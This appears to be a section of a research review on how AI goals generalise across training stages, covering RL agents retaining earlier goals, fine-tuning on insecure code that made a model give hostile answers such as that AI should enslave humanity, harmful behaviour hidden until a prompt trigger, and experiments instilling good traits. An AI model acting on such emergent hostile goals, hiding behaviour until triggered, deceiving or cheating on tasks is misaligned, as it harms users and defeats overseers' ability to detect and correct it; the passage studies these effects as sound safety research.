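Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple version of the multi-stage training that language models go through. Their agents learned to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 × 8 cells. Some agents then trained on a second object. Each stage lasted three million steps. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one they reached first, covering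 all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with a colour and shapes that had never appeared in training.

Nothing in training required consistent choices between objects, but the agents mostly made them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents also kept goals from the first stage after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them.

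To predict these preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young give each colour and shape a value and add up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed target. If all features are equally noticeable and never confused with one another, each of the goal's two features rises by

(target − current value of the goal) / 2

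Take a target of 4 and an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| Feature | At the start | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second stage, red already supplies half the target value, so the ring's value rises by only 1. It would have risen by 2 if the first goal had been a black cross. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4. By the formula above, it would choose the cross 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

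In the full method, some features can be more noticeable than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted these numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

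These agents' goals carried over to new situations, but not always in the way their latest training was meant to ensure. Such persistence could help developers who instil a good goal early, but it could also preserve a bad one. The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run for each sequence of goals. Unlike the systems in Soares's prediction, the agents also didn't become much more capable between training and testing.

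### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model's behaviour can carry over much further than its trainers expect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. They then asked it unrelated questions. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost none.

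The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of code, but with users stating in their requests that they needed it for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the same change, so insecure code alone isn't the cause. The code seems to matter because of what it implies about whoever would write it without being asked. Later researchers proposed that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that narrow training on bad behaviour selects a harmful one, which then affects its answers on every subject.

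Most of the model's answers remained harmless, even on the selected questions, so it wasn't consistently pursuing a harmful goal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that common countermeasures can hide the harmful behaviour until something in the prompt triggers it.

Good behaviour might spread from narrow training, as bad behaviour can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and benefit to users than a model trained with the same amount of computation on the usual data alone, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After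 a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. Models trained on the full range of good behaviour also kept more of it after researchers fine-tuned them to give bad medical answers. These results count against the idea that trained values are always shallow.

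Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for something like the general factor in animal intelligence. They compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of good behaviour, and a single factor explained 28.2% of the variation. That is more than the roughly 21% expected at most by chance, but less than the 30% that animal studies usually require. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, so a model that is honest in one situation may still behave badly in another. Part of the shared variation could come from newer models being better at most things.

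Training a model on documents about good behaviour seems to have a weaker effect than rewarding it for behaving well. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. A second copy was trained on documents about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On questions similar to the documents, the first copy behaved best and the second worst. In more varied conversations, the first two did about equally well and no worse than the third. When the models acted as agents, their behaviour was indistinguishable on average.

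Anthropic obtained a stronger effect from documents in an experiment about cheese. It trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by favouring American products. It then fine-tuned both models identically on which cheeses to prefer, and each generalised to the value in its documents. The fine-tuning data fitted both values, much as the CoinRun levels fitted both goals, and the documents determined which one each model learned. OpenAI's later training was in mathematics, programming and similar reasoning, which gave its models little opportunity to practise what their documents described. That could explain its weaker effect, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

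### Measuring goals and abilities together

Testing whether abilities carry over further than goals requires measuring both in the same system as it faces situations less and less like its training. Most of these experiments held ability roughly constant and measured only behaviour. The coin experiment compared the two, but in its training levels the intended goal and its rival led to the same behaviour.

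Ren and colleagues' work on imitating mathematical solutions comes closer. Their model's abilities carried over to other subjects, but it refused harmful requests less often, as Soares would expect. However, the cause may have been the style of reasoning it imitated rather than its greater ability. The beneficial-trait experiment suggests the opposite, but its models learned good behaviour alongside their other training, so it doesn't show whether that behaviour would last if the models later became much more capable.

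Researchers could repeat Pope's proposed test with each new advance, and a series of failures would be a warning well before any sharp left turn. A series of successes would be less conclusive, because Soares and Byrnes are concerned with systems that discover new options on their own over long periods. A closer test, which none of these experiments ran, would let an agent accumulate its own discoveries for months in a contained environment, with its goals measured before and after.
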